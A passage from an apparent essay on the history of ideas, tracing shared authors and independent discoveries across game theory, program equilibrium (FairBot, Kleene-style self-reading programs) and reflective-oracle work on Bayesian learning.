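The two communities also had more opportunities for contact than their references suggest. A shorter version of the 2015 paper appeared in the proceedings of a logic conference in Taipei. The editors of the proceedings included Wiebe van der Hoek, who had worked on program equilibrium, and Wesley Holliday, who published on the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox a year later. An editor may know of a paper without using it, so this shows only that influence was possible.

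### Authors who worked on more than one of the problems

Hutter is the most important link between Bayesian learning and reflective oracles. He listed the grain-of-truth problem in 2009 and co-wrote the 2024 paper, by which time he was at both Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. His co-authors were at the University of Waterloo, the AI company Anthropic and Median Group, a small research organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund associated with effective altruism, partly funded the work. By then it was hard to assign such work to either academia or the safety community.

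In economics, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the theorem on rational learning in 1993 and, with Adam Kalai and Dov Samet, the folk theorem for conditional commitments in 2010. Barasz and colleagues, writing about programs that read each other, cite the 2010 article but not the 1993 one. Leike and colleagues, writing about players who learn about each other, do the reverse. Fallenstein co-wrote both of these later papers. The two subjects therefore have researchers in common, but these reference lists don't connect them.

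### What independent discovery means here

Citation counts are a misleading measure of how much these papers rely on game theory. Barasz and colleagues cite more works on the subject than Wyeth and colleagues do in their later paper, but only the later paper relies on a game theorist's theorem for a main result.

People can also discover the same thing independently because they start from the same ideas. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because whatever one decides, the other will decide too. Howard discussed this argument in 1988. Hofstadter called the idea "superrationality", and Barasz and colleagues cite both him and Rapoport. Anyone who combines the argument with Kleene's recursion theorem is close to finding the exact-copy program. Slepnev seems to have found the program without learning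 of it from Howard or Tennenholtz, but he had earlier ideas to build on.

The same is true of attempts to improve on it. A commenter on *Reformalizing PD* objected that comparing texts would reject an otherwise identical program with one extra code comment, and suggested model checking as a way to compare what programs do. Van der Hoek and colleagues applied model checking to program equilibrium in 2011. They had their own good reasons to use it, because the technique was standard in their field and the weakness of text comparison is easy to notice.

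People sometimes don't recognize that they have found the same thing. The rule in Slepnev's 2010 post searches for a proof that both programs return the same value, while FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates. *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that these two conditions and James Payor's later one are all equivalent. A literature search for one version could easily miss the others.

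The best evidence of independent discovery is usually the discoverers' own account. Howard, for example, remarked that he learned of McAfee's result just before publication. Without that remark, a reader who saw McAfee in Howard's references would naturally conclude that Howard had taken the idea from him.
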